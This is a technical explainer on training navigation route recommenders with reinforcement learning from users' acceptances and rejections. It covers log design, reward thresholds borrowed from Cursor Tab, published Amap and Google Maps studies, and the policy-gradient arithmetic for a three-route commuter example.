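# Training a Deployed Route Recommender on Users' Acceptances and Rejections

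## How a route recommender learns, and where the user's answer comes in

A route recommender is software that suggests a path through a road network to a traveller's chosen destination. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Amap, a Chinese service owned by Alibaba, are examples. The traveller may drive the suggested route, leave it halfway, or choose another. The service can learn from these responses through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and shifts towards those that score higher. The service counts an accepted route as a success and a rejected one as a failure, and adjusts what it recommends next.

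### Roads, requests and policies

A computer represents a road network as a directed graph, which is a set of points (nodes) connected by one-way links (edges). Usually the nodes are junctions and the edges are stretches of road, so a two-way street becomes two edges. Each edge has numbers attached, such as its length, toll or expected travel time. *A Survey of Route Recommendations* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) defines a request as a start node, an end node and optional extras such as a departure time or a maximum cost. A route is an ordered chain of edges from the start to the end.

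A city has too many routes between two points for any program to compare them all, so commercial services work in two stages. A search algorithm collects candidates, and a ranking model picks among them. *Towards Full Candidate Interaction* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a ranking model at Amap that receives about 125 candidates per request and returns one.

The policy is the rule that gives the probability of recommending each route for a given request and traffic situation. The state is the information the service has before it chooses, such as the origin, destination, time of day, traffic and perhaps the traveller's history. The action is the recommended route, and the reward is the number the learning algorithm tries to maximize. Designers choose how to define the reward. *Personalized and Context-aware Route Planning for Edge-assisted Vehicles*, a 2024 simulation study, gave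 the driver's satisfaction a weight of 0.6, travel time 0.3 and congestion 0.1. The simplest choice is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection.

A commuter has three ways to work: route A by motorway, route B by a main road and route C through residential streets. The first version of the policy recommends each with probability 1/3. Among users who make this trip, the true approval rates are 0.60 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.30 for C, but the service does not have these numbers. If approval leads to acceptance, the policy gets an average of (0.60 + 0.55 + 0.30) / 3, or about 0.483 acceptances per trip. Always recommending A would get 0.60. Regret is the total loss compared with making the best choice every time. Here it grows by about 0.117 per trip, or 35 lost acceptances in 300 trips.

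The service has to find out that A is best before it can switch to it. Suppose that the first user who gets A rejects it and the first who gets B accepts. A policy that always shows the route with the best record so far will then stay with B for good, because A's record stays at zero and B's can never fall that low. It will lose 0.05 per trip without any sign that something is wrong. Avoiding this requires exploration, which means recommending a route that is not currently rated best to learn how good it is. Exploration gives some users worse routes, and in this example most of the loss falls on those who get C.

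### One decision per trip, or one per turn

In the commuter example, the service makes one decision per trip. It picks a whole route based on the situation and receives one reward, and its choice has no effect on the next request. Researchers call this a contextual bandit problem, after the casino's "one-armed bandit". In a bandit problem, a player faces several levers with unknown payouts, and here the context gives a hint about which to pull.

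Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues worked out the theory of this case at Google Research in *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (2021). In their model, each route has d features, such as travel time, number of turns and distance. The user has a hidden weight for each feature, and a route's value is the weighted sum of its features. After each recommendation, the service learns which route the user took, but not how much the user liked it. Regret is the difference in value between the best available route and the recommended one, added up over T trips. Their algorithm's regret grows at most in proportion to d log T, however many routes are available, so the average regret per trip shrinks towards zero as T grows.

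The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that the user always takes the best route there is. Gollapudi and colleagues also study a weaker version, in which the user takes a route at least as good as the best one on the list. In that version, the service must show at least two routes, because a user shown only one at a time can accept every one, and the algorithm learns nothing. An acceptance is therefore weaker evidence when the user had no other route to compare.

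In a Markov decision process, by contrast, each decision sets the state for the next. On a road network, the state is the segment the car is on, and the action is the choice of the next segment. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small extract of the Shanghai network as an example, with 714 segments as states. Each segment has separate rewards for fuel, comfort and time. The policy is meant to maximize the total reward over the whole route, so a slow first segment can be worth taking if it leads to a fast road.

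The bandit suits advice given before departure, when there are few candidate routes and the user accepts or rejects the whole route. A commuter who rejects route B does not indicate which part of it was the problem. The turn-by-turn model suits rerouting during a trip and learning from recorded drives, which contain a choice at every junction. It also does not require a list of candidate routes.

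Even when every action is a whole route, recommendations can have effects that outlast the trip, and a bandit does not account for them. *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (Guo, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates evacuations on the highways of Eastern Massachusetts. Its state includes the traffic already on the road and a running measure of how well past advice turned out, because both affect what happens to the next group of travellers. In the simulations, planning ahead gave lower mean costs than choosing the best action for the current period only, even when the short-sighted planner knew exactly how travellers respond to advice.

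### The loop in a deployed service

Once the policy is in service, learning becomes a cycle. With the commuter as the example, one turn of it runs as follows.

1. The commuter requests a route to work. The service assembles the state from the origin, the destination, the time and the current traffic.
2. Version 1 of the policy draws one of the three routes, each with probability 1/3. Say it draws B.
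3. The commuter responds by setting off on B, choosing something else, or giving no clear sign.
4. The trip takes place. The phone's position trace shows which roads the commuter drove, how long they took, and whether the commuter left B partway.
5. The service writes a log record with the state, the candidates, the route shown, the policy version, the response and the course of the trip. The record also holds the propensity, the probability with which the policy chose the route it showed (here 1/3). The service has to store it at the time of the choice, since later versions will assign other probabilities.
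6. A learning algorithm turns each record into a reward and changes the policy so that routes with higher rewards become more probable.
7. After testing, the service releases the result as version 2.

Version 2 then determines which routes the next users see, and so which responses the next log can contain. This is the main difference from training on a fixed collection of examples. If version 2 rarely recommends C, the service will learn little more about C.

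Responses to version 1 are on-policy data only while version 1 is being updated. Once engineers start to update version 2, the old responses come from a different policy, and the algorithm can no longer treat them as a fair sample of the current policy's choices. This is common because feedback is delayed. For example, a commuter may set off under version 1 and arrive after the release of version 2.

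The simulation by Guo, Shen and colleagues has the same cycle of deciding, observing and learning. A traveller who declines the advice takes a default route, the one he or she would have taken anyway. When the recommended route is also the default, the planner observes the traveller driving it but cannot determine whether the advice played any part. The planner therefore learns about the traveller's judgement only from an informative recommendation, one that differs from the default. If the commuter always drives A out of habit, the planner learns nothing from an "accepted" A but does learn from an accepted B.

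### Measured times, past trips and responses

A recommender can learn from the travel times it measures, from trips that drivers chose themselves, and from responses to its own recommendations. These are easy to confuse because a single position trace may supply all three.

A route recommender can learn travel times without users' opinions. *Tree Ensembles for Contextual Bandits* (2024) applied bandit algorithms to navigation on Luxembourg's road network. The uncertain quantity was the time needed to cross each road segment, which varies with roadworks, congestion and traffic lights. An algorithm of this kind can find the fastest route, but it cannot learn from travel times alone that people dislike that route.

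Researchers have inferred drivers' preferences from past trips for two decades. According to Pan, Wu and colleagues in *Preference-based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Historical Route Estimation*, the TRIP system of 2006 inferred what drivers liked by comparing their travel times with average ones, and then generated similar routes. *Learn-n-Route* (2021) describes TRIP and a 2011 system as early personal advisers that took account of the roads a driver already knew.

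The largest published effort of this type is Google's *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), which treats some 200 million road segments as states and the turns between them as actions. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from observed behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The algorithm guesses a reward for each segment, predicts which routes travellers would take if those rewards were right, and compares the prediction with real trips. It then raises the reward for segments that drivers used more than predicted, lowers it for segments they used less, and repeats the process.

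Google's version saves computation by modelling the first few steps as a probabilistic choice and the rest as a shortest-path search. Ten probabilistic steps gave the best accuracy, and training ran 70% faster than with the standard method. Because the model learns a weight for each road segment instead of a policy, the service can compute and store these weights in advance, then answer requests with an ordinary fast search.

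Route quality improved by 15.9% for driving and 24.1% for mopeds and other two-wheelers, compared with a baseline that used the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. These are relative gains in the share of suggested routes that exactly matched the route driven. For driving worldwide, that share rose from about 43% to just under 50%, so about half of driving trips still differed from the suggested route. The method can also correct for errors in the map. In Nottingham, for example, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned from users' trips to send people through.

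Later work has mostly extended this approach rather than replacing it. In 2025, Pan and colleagues applied learning from past routes to delivery rounds, using a reward that combines short distance with similarity to drivers' past rounds. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) argues that most learned models stop at route probabilities or hidden rewards, and aims to recover the costs that a particular driver perceives on each road. As of August 2026, a survey, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still cited the Google Maps study as a leading large-scale application.

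Google collected its trips while users had navigation switched on, so its own earlier suggestions had presumably shaped many of the routes drivers took. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) raise this as a general objection in *Customizable and Jointly Optimized Route Planning*. They report that over 95% of online-navigation users follow the top-ranked route, so a model trained on their trips partly learns to repeat the old recommender. To avoid this, they learn only quantities that they take to be independent of the ranking, such as travel time, and define a preference separately as a goal with limits. For instance, "avoid congestion" can mean the least congested route that is at most 20% longer and slower than the best available.

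Responses are direct evidence about the recommendation, and an early design already included most of the steps needed to learn from them. Campigotto, Rudloff and colleagues (2016), in *Personalized and situation-aware multimodal route recommendations*, proposed FAVOUR, an adviser for trips by car, bicycle and public transport. A new user first answers a few questions about home, work and available vehicles, which gives a rough starting profile, a set of weights for scoring routes. The user then compares pairs of realistic routes. During normal use, the system revises the profile after each route the user actually takes. The chance that the user prefers route r to route q is 1 / (1 + exp(U(q) − U(r))), where U is a route's score under those weights, so equal scores give one half. The published test used a small group of survey participants and covered only the paired comparisons, leaving the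 stage that learns from real trips untested.

### What public evidence there is

No public navigation service appears to have published an account of updating a policy live on acceptances and rejections. In the closest published cases, Amap takes the more cautious approach of collecting trips, training a new model offline, trying it on a share of live requests, and then releasing it. The ranking model of Guo, Wang and colleagues, in production for over two years, treats the candidate that overlaps most with the route the user drove as the right answer, and gives less weight to trips that match no candidate well.

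Its successors have deliberately kept this order. *SCASRec* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a deployed Amap model that builds a list of routes step by step. The team trained it on logged behaviour to avoid the "unsafe exploration" of reinforcement learning, and built a reinforcement-learning variant for comparison. The variant ranked the route actually driven first less often, in 68.6% of cases against 71.6% on Amap's own data and in 32.9% against 42.6% on a second dataset. However, both comparisons used logged trips, so they do not show what a policy could gain from new responses to its own suggestions.

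The live figures from these services should also be read with care. Zhao and colleagues report that 95% of users followed the top route, but also that between 35% and 39% deviated from it in a live test in Beijing and Shanghai. Presumably the first number counts people who set off on the route and the second counts those who later left it. If so, the same trip can be an acceptance or a rejection depending on when the service records it.

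The evidence for the complete loop comes from several separate kinds of work. Route-choice studies observe when travellers follow advice, but the adviser is usually fixed. Theory gives guarantees for idealised users, and traffic simulations run every step with travellers whose behaviour the modeller specifies. In laboratory experiments, real people train software agents by approving or disapproving of their actions, though seldom on tasks involving roads. Other kinds of deployed systems learn from acceptances and rejections at large scale, but in them one user's choice does not slow the next user's journey. The example of the commuter with three routes only illustrates the arithmetic, and its approval shares are invented.

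## Recording a response and setting its reward

A navigation service can learn what a user thought of a route from several events in a trip. The user taps a route to start guidance, drives some of it, may turn off it, and occasionally rates the trip afterwards. These signals often conflict. *A General Framework for Debiasing in CTR Prediction* (Chu, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a live test at Amap in which users went straight to the first of three listed routes in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the group. *R4* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined 29.7 million Amap trips in Beijing and found that drivers left their chosen route on 33% of them.

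A designer therefore has to store enough about each trip to tell these events apart, and then decide which of them to reward. The evidence on recording responses comes mostly from navigation companies' logs and live tests, plus one small interview study. The best-documented case of setting rewards is Cursor, a code editor that retrains a model on its users' acceptances and rejections within hours.

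### The log entry

The table shows one possible record for the commuter who asks for a way to work and gets route B. The numbers are invented.

| Field | Commuter's entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Home to work, Tuesday 07:40, traffic at that time, policy version 1 | Reconstructs the situation in which the policy chose |
| Candidates | A, B and C | Gives the alternatives |
| Routes shown, in order | B only | Separates a refused route from one the user never saw |
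| Propensity | 1/3 | Lets later versions reuse the record |
| Predicted times | A 30 min, B 26 min, C 24 min | Preserves what the service believed at the time |
| Estimated default route | A | Shows whether the recommendation was informative |
| Tap | Started guidance on B | Records the first answer |
| Route driven | 5 km of B, then 7 km of other roads | Records what the commuter did |
| Point of departure | 5 km along B; ignored two attempts to return | Helps to separate a mistake from a decision |
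| Later rating | None | Adds an opinion formed after the trip |

*DSFNet* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes Amap's published logs, which store the routes the user selected, where and how often the user left them, the candidate routes and the circumstances of the request. Each time the user leaves the route, the service recommends a new one from the car's current position, so one trip can contain several recommendations and responses. Each recommendation and its response need their own record, with a shared trip number to link the records from the same trip.

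To get a single label per trip, Yu and colleagues reconstruct the route the user drove. They mark the candidate that overlaps most with it as positive and all the others as negative. The negatives include the displayed routes that did not match, plus one drawn at random from the remaining candidates, which the user may never have seen. This is a reasonable way to train a ranking model, but a user cannot reject a route they were never shown, so a service that wants to learn from rejections has to distinguish negatives that were displayed from those that were not.

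The order of the routes matters for a similar reason. Chu and colleagues describe four ways a driver can end up on a route. The driver may have seen it and liked it, or taken the first route on the list out of habit and regretted it. A driver who knows the area may choose a good route without having seen it on the screen, and another may take a wrong turn onto a bad one. All four produce the same position trace, so without the display order, nobody can later estimate how much of a route's success came from being listed first.

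### Different measures of acceptance

Suppose B is 10 km long and the commuter leaves it halfway, then drives another 7 km to work. The full trip is 12 km, of which 5 km match the recommendation. Published systems would give this trip quite different scores.

- The coverage rate of Guo, Wang and colleagues divides the shared length by the length of all roads on either route. That gives 5/17, or 0.29.
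- Chu and colleagues divide the shared length by the length of the trip, which gives 5/12, or 0.42.
- Dividing by the length of the recommended route gives 5/10, or 0.50.
- Cheng and colleagues record a deviation as soon as the driver leaves the chosen route, so the trip is simply a failure.

Chu and colleagues also use a "yaw rate", which counts only trips that leave all the recommended routes. If the app had also listed A and the commuter had switched from B to A, the switch would count as a deviation for Cheng and colleagues but not toward the yaw rate. A service should keep the trace of each trip so it can recompute the label when it changes its definition of a deviation.

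These differences make it hard to compare deviation rates across companies or years. In a live Beijing test with roughly 80,000 page views per method, Cheng and colleagues measured deviation rates of 46.5% for the shortest route, 40.9% for the fastest and 36.2% for their own model. Guo, Wang and colleagues presented the newest field results in September 2026, but reported only differences from Amap's previous model. The new model lowered the deviation rate by 0.8 percentage points, while recommending the fastest route raised it by 4.7. In both tests, the deviation rate was about five percentage points lower for personalised ranking than for the fastest route.

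A model could lower its deviation rate without improving satisfaction if it sent everyone onto motorways, where drivers have few places to turn off. Cheng and colleagues checked for this. Their model recommended slightly less motorway than a simpler model (5.6 km per route against 5.7 km) and almost as many turns (11.5 against 11.9), so a lack of exits probably does not explain the improvement.

### Why drivers leave the route

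Logs record where a driver left the recommended route but not why. In *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes*, Samson and Sumi (2019) asked 17 drivers, mostly from the Philippines and Japan, about their reasons. The drivers recorded 65 trips with a dashboard camera and a screen recording of the navigation app. The researchers traced the recommended and actual routes, found 153 deviations, and cut video clips running from ten seconds before each deviation to ten seconds after it. They showed each driver the clips in an interview that usually lasted 60 to 90 minutes.

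On 28 of the 65 trips, the driver had already decided at the start to take a regular route. Some kept the app on anyway, one for traffic updates and another because he hoped it would learn his usual route. After some months, it still did not suggest that route first. On the other 37 trips, the drivers chose a recommended route. Familiarity was their most common consideration, and speed was a factor in only about a fifth of these choices.

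Practical objections played a part in 94% of deviations. Drivers avoided tolls when there was no congestion to escape, and left routes that looked roundabout or counterintuitive. Conditions on the road played a part in 34%, for example when a street was blocked or the traffic did not match the app's map. In 27%, the driver found the road unsuitable because it was narrow, poorly lit or full of pedestrians. The percentages add up to more than 100% because drivers gave more than one reason for about half of the deviations. In other cases, drivers left the route by mistake.

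Trips with at least one deviation took an average of 3.1 minutes longer than the app predicted for the recommended route, although the results varied widely. No driver thought that deviating had made the trip longer. Part of the gap may come from the app's optimistic predictions, but the finding suggests that drivers' satisfaction is a poor measure of travel time. The study had only 17 participants, recruited by word of mouth and through social networks, so it is better evidence for the range of reasons for deviating than for how common each one is.

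*Personalized Route Recommendation Based on User Habits for Vehicle Navigation* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) is a larger study that used only logs, covering about 290,000 trips by 10,000 private-car users in Chinese cities over a month. It defines a route's inconsistency rate as the share of the driven distance that did not match the route, so the commuter's trip on B would score 7/12, or 0.58. A neural network uses the user's past behaviour and the sequence of road segments to predict how badly a candidate route will match, and the service recommends the candidate with the lowest predicted mismatch.

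On about 25,600 test trips, the fastest route had a mean inconsistency rate of 39.0%, while the network's choice had a rate of 30.3%. Predictions were worse for longer trips. The data also contained distinct groups of users, including people who avoided tolls, people who preferred wide roads and people who took scenic routes along rivers or parks. One driver may therefore leave a toll motorway because of a stable preference, and another because of a passing errand. Huang and colleagues compared new recommendations with past trips, so they could not observe whether drivers would have followed them.

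### Deciding the hard cases

Many departures from a route don't reflect the user's opinion of it, so the service needs a fixed rule for each common case. The rules below are design judgements, informed by these studies but not tested in them.

What a driver does after missing a turn is the best clue to whether it was a mistake. Someone who made a mistake will probably follow the app's directions back to the route, while someone who left on purpose will ignore them. Samson and Sumi found that apps often assumed a missed turn and kept directing drivers back to a route they had deliberately left. The service could count the trip as accepted if the driver rejoins the route at the first opportunity, and as left partway if the driver ignores two attempts to direct them back. It should still record the missed turn, because a junction that many people miss makes a route worse to drive. One of Samson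 and Sumi's participants had to turn right in 100 metres, where there were four corners close together.

A driver who reaches a closed road has to leave the recommended route, so the service should send the location to the people who maintain the map and keep the trip out of the preference data. If it records a rejection instead, the policy may keep avoiding the road long after it reopens.

Cheng and colleagues removed trips in which drivers stopped for fuel or changed their destination, and reported that such cases were rare and easy to identify. A less strict rule is to keep the trip but ignore the detour when judging it. However, errands sometimes determine the choice of route. One of Samson and Sumi's drivers picked a route because it had a petrol station, and another because it passed a particular restaurant. If the service knows about an errand in advance, the request should include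 it.

The last stretch of a trip needs its own rule. On 25 of the 65 trips in the interview study, the driver deviated only once, near the start or the end, often because a car park was full. Ignoring deviations within, say, 300 metres of the destination would remove many of these false rejections.

When a driver follows half of a route, a yes-or-no label discards useful information. Chu and colleagues instead trained on the share of the trip that matched the recommendation. This share can overstate approval, because the first kilometres out of a neighbourhood may be the same on every sensible route. The log should therefore include how much of the followed stretch lay on roads where the driver had an alternative.

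Some users give no clear answer because they only look up the travel time and close the app, or because the phone loses its signal. Yu and colleagues discard trips in which the user ends navigation early, to keep noise out of the data. This can hide real rejections, since a user who dislikes a route may switch off the guidance. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open reproduction of Cursor's method that instead records a rejection if the user does not accept a code suggestion within ten seconds or makes another edit. Ten seconds without a response is fairly good evidence of disinterest in a code editor, but a driver may not respond because they need both hands on the wheel. A route recommender should store such cases as "no clear sign" and track how many there are. It should not give them a reward of zero by default, because the zeros would affect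 the average.

### Acceptances that carry no information

The service learns nothing about how readily the commuter follows advice when the commuter accepts A, the default route. Suppose the service assigns equal probability to two types of commuter, one who follows unfamiliar advice 80% of the time and one who follows it only 20% of the time. If it recommends B and the commuter takes it, Bayes' rule raises the probability of the more compliant type from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. If it recommends A instead, both types are certain to drive A, so the probability stays at 0.5 however many times this happens.

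To apply this, the service has to estimate the default route. In their evacuation model, Guo, Shen and colleagues use the shortest route in free-flowing traffic as a stand-in for the familiar or direct road that people fall back on. An everyday service can estimate the default better for regular users from trips they made without guidance, or with the app open while they ignored it. The estimate can still be wrong. If a commuter rejects a recommendation that matches the estimated default, most likely the habit has changed or something unusual happened that day.

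Most real cases lie in between. B may share its first 4 km with A and then diverge. Only staying on B after the fork shows that the commuter was willing to leave the usual route, so the log should treat the commuter's response as given at the fork.

### Finding the segment that caused a rejection

A commuter who rejects route B before setting out may object to one narrow street, a toll, a difficult left turn or the total length. Leaving the route during the trip gives a better clue to the reason, but the road the driver wants to avoid may be well past the point where they turned off. One driver in the interview study turned left early because the next big intersection had a traffic light with a long wait.

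Comparing the recommended route with the one actually driven narrows down the possible reasons for the choice, because roads common to both cannot explain it. Guo, Wang and colleagues therefore calculate time, distance and other features separately for the parts that do not overlap. Their model then scores each kind of feature. In one example, the first route scores higher than the second overall because its advantages in time (+0.43) and distance (+0.36) outweigh its harder manoeuvres (−0.17) and narrower roads (−0.21). These scores explain the model's choice by attribute, but they do not identify a particular street, and their reliability depends on the model's accuracy.

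A model can assign blame to individual segments by treating the cost of a route as the sum of its segments' costs. *GenMRP* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, which Amap has deployed. The system converts route costs into choice probabilities, with lower-cost routes more likely, and is trained to give a high probability to the candidate closest to the route the user drove. The segments include the turn at the junction, so an awkward left turn can have its own cost.

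In the simplest version of this approach, each training step takes the predicted probability that the driver uses a segment, subtracts 1 if the driver did use it, and changes the segment's cost in proportion to the result. Say the model considers routes A and B equally likely, and the commuter drives A. A segment on both routes had a predicted probability of 1 and was used, so its cost does not change. Each segment only on B had a predicted probability of 0.5 and was not used, so its cost rises by half the step size. The cost of each segment only on A falls by the same amount.

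One trip therefore raises the cost of all of B's own segments equally. Suppose B has three of them, and another driver later chooses a route that uses the first two over an equally likely route that avoids them. The cost of those two falls by half a step, back to where it began, and only the third segment's cost remains higher. Trips that overlap in different ways can thus isolate a bad segment without any driver reporting it. Wang and colleagues use a neural network that calculates the costs from road features, traffic and the user's history, so the increase also spreads to similar roads. They assume that a route many people drive over a long period has satisfied them. This assumption is least reliable where people had little choice.

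Cheng and colleagues found evidence that patterns of deviation can reveal defects in map data. Their model learned a set of numbers for each road segment, and they looked for segments whose numbers did not fit the attributes on the map. One segment was 3 metres wide but recorded as 6. Another was under construction but marked as open, and a third was a private village road that most drivers could not enter.

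Asking the user is more direct. After a departure from the route, once the car has stopped, an app could offer choices such as "too narrow", "closed" or "never this road". These answers need their own field in the log. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that lets Instagram and Facebook users edit a list of their inferred interests. The system stores users' edits separately from the model's inferences, and the edits take precedence until the user changes them. Users who reviewed their lists rated about 88.5% of the inferred interests as accurate, leaving roughly one in nine to correct. In a route recommender, the same design would preserve a user's instruction to avoid a road even if they drove down it once, perhaps because of a diversion.

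### Deriving the reward from a target

Once the service has labelled the responses, it needs to turn them into numbers. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, begin with a target: the software should show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. They assign +0.75 to an acceptance, −0.25 to a rejection and 0 to showing nothing. If p is the probability of acceptance, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

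0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive exactly when p is above 0.25. A policy that maximizes the reward therefore shows suggestions above that threshold and withholds them below it, without a separate rule. To set a different threshold t, the designer makes the acceptance reward 1 − t and the rejection reward −t, so the expected reward becomes p − t. Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the threshold, because the threshold depends only on their ratio.

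For the commuter's routes, the expected rewards are 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 for A, 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30 for B and 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05 for C. All three are better than recommending nothing, and A is the best. Subtracting 0.25 from every route's expected reward does not change the routes' order or the regret from choosing the wrong one, so it matters only when the policy is allowed to recommend nothing. With a threshold of 0.40, C's expected reward would be −0.10, and recommending nothing would be better than showing C.

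The service can use the same values to reward a partly followed route. If the driver follows a share s of it, the reward is 0.75s − 0.25(1 − s), or s − 0.25, so following half the route gives 0.25. This formula counts every kilometre equally, so it works best if s is measured only over the stretch where the driver had a real alternative.

### Cursor Tab

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next and displays the change as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. The model runs whenever the programmer types or moves the cursor, and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues wanted to reduce unwanted suggestions, which interrupt programmers' work. Even a perfect model cannot always predict what the programmer intends, so part of the task is to identify when to show no suggestion.

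One solution is a separate filter. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the programmer Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and the user's response to the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor's team instead trained the Tab model itself to decide whether to make a suggestion, so that the decision would draw on the model's understanding of the code. The +0.75 and −0.25 values are a simplified example. The reward in the product also depends on the size of a suggestion and the possibility of moving on to other places in the code.

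Because the training method needs on-policy data, Cursor has to release each new version to users and collect their responses before it can calculate the next update. At the time of the post, one cycle took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.

If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Most of the benefit would then have come from removing suggestions that users would have rejected. That helps people who dislike interruptions, but it does not show that the model became better at writing code. Cursor published no details of how it compared the two models.

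RLinf reproduced the method with a small open model but didn't have enough real users to supply the responses, so another language model scored the suggestions from 0 to 10. The average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9. The experiment shows that the training loop can improve a model when feedback is plentiful and consistent, but it gives no evidence about human acceptances.

### What does not carry over to the road

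Cursor can show nothing because the programmer can continue typing. A traveller who asks for directions still has to get somewhere, and if the screen is empty they will take their default route or, if they don't know the city, may get lost. Showing nothing therefore has no natural value of zero. For an ordinary request, the service has to return its best permissible route even if p is below 0.25, though it could respond to a low p by displaying several routes side by side.

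The threshold fits better when the traveller is already on the way and the app could suggest a change. Showing nothing then means staying on the current route, which is usually safe. Samson and Sumi found that apps, especially Waze, rerouted drivers for very small gains, which some participants found annoying. One driver said he would switch to a new route if it saved at least 10 minutes, but would keep to a familiar one if it saved only 2 to 5. A policy with a rejection penalty could learn not to suggest the new route in the second case.

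An accepted code suggestion is useful even if it matches what the programmer was about to type, because it saves the typing, but recommending a driver's usual route saves the driver little. A recommender that copied Cursor's reward could receive +0.75 each time it told a commuter to take the usual road.

A programmer can judge a short suggestion almost at once, while a driver who taps a route accepts it before experiencing it. In the live test by Cheng and colleagues, the average recommended route had a predicted time of about 33 minutes. A two-hour update cycle would capture most of these trips but miss many long ones, so the training data would contain too many short journeys. The limited number of requests is a further constraint. The live test by Chu and colleagues included 10% of users and handled about 500,000 requests a day, a small fraction of Cursor's traffic, and a city's requests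 are spread over a very large number of different journeys.

### Adding travel time and safety

If the reward depended only on acceptance, the recommender would favour a popular slow route over a slightly less popular fast one. A designer can subtract a penalty for extra minutes, but only when the traveller accepts the route, since a traveller who rejects it doesn't spend that time. If a route takes m minutes longer than the fastest permissible one and the penalty is λ per minute, an acceptance earns 0.75 − λm. The expected reward is then p − 0.25 − pλm. With the predicted times from the commuter's log, a penalty of 0.03 per minute puts B's expected reward above A's.

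| Route | Acceptance probability | Reward without time | Extra minutes | Reward with time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.35 | 6 | 0.242 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 2 | 0.267 |
| C | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.050 |

The two are equal when λ is 0.02. Below that, the policy recommends A. The designer has to decide how much delay a gain in acceptance is worth when choosing λ, because training data cannot determine this. Cheng and colleagues found the same trade-off in a real service. Their model's routes had a predicted time 52 seconds longer than the fastest routes, but a deviation rate 4.7 percentage points lower. The model's routes also had lower tolls, which may explain part of the difference.

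Predicted travel times are suitable for comparing the candidates at the moment of choice. Measured times show how long the trip actually took, including delays from accidents and sudden congestion that the policy could not foresee. Storing both lets the service correct its predictions without penalizing a sensible recommendation for those delays.

Safety has to be treated differently because people accept dangerous and illegal routes, often assuming that the app has checked them. *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, a report from the Swiss National Science Foundation, describes cars and delivery trucks in Herisau that repeatedly get stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles. The drivers follow their navigation instead of the signs. Until the vehicle stopped, each driver would look the same in the log as a satisfied user.

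The service should remove routes with unsafe roads from the list of candidates before the policy chooses. If unsafe roads only reduced the reward, a sufficiently popular or fast route could make up for the penalty, and exploration could still select an unsafe one. If C ran through a street closed to through traffic, it would be ineligible even if 95% of users accepted it. The logged propensity should be calculated over the routes that remain.

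Legal restrictions are easy to express as a filter, but crash risk is a matter of degree. Automotive Fleet's *Study* (2022) reports that Texas A&M University researchers compared routes between five metropolitan areas and found that a route with an 8% shorter travel time could carry a 23% higher crash risk. A designer could exclude any route whose estimated risk is, for example, more than 10% above that of the safest reasonable alternative. This rule would exclude the faster route in the Texas example if the slower one was the safest available. The recommender would then use acceptance and travel time only to choose among the remaining routes.

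## Turning responses into policy updates

A reward of +0.75 for an accepted route can change a policy in different ways, depending on the rule that turns rewards into updates. The rules differ mainly in how they interpret the user's response. An acceptance could be treated as a reward to maximize, a rating of the route, a sign that the route beat the service's usual advice, a vote for the right answer, or a choice between two options. The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) identifies correctly interpreting such signals as one of the main challenges of learning from human approval.

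The evidence on these rules comes from mathematics, one traffic simulation, and laboratory experiments in which people trained virtual dogs, game-playing programs and a small robot. None of the experiments involved drivers responding to a navigation app.

### Policy gradient: the response as a reward

A policy gradient method changes the policy directly, so that an action becomes more likely when a high reward follows it. In the simplest form, which Ronald Williams introduced in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, each route i has a score θ(i), and the policy recommends it with probability

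π(i) = exp(θ(i)) / [exp(θ(A)) + exp(θ(B)) + exp(θ(C))].

After the service shows a route and receives the reward r, the scores change as follows, where α is the learning rate:

- the score of the route shown changes by α × r × (1 − π), with π the probability it had
- the score of every other route changes by −α × r × π, with π that route's own probability.

For the commuter, all three scores start at 0, which gives each route a probability of 1/3. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5 and the commuter accepts A. A's score rises by 0.5 × 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.25, and the scores of B and C each fall by 0.5 × 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.125. The new probabilities are about 0.42 for A and 0.29 for each of the others. If the commuter rejects A instead, its score falls by 0.083 and the others rise by 0.042, so the probabilities become about 0.31, 0.35 and 0.35. The rejection has a smaller effect because its reward is a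 third as large in magnitude. It also raises the scores of B and C equally, although the commuter gave no opinion on either.

In a real recommender, a neural network calculates the scores from the features of the route and the trip, and the algorithm changes the scores by adjusting the network's weights. When one commuter accepts A, the recommender therefore also becomes more likely to suggest similar routes on similar trips.

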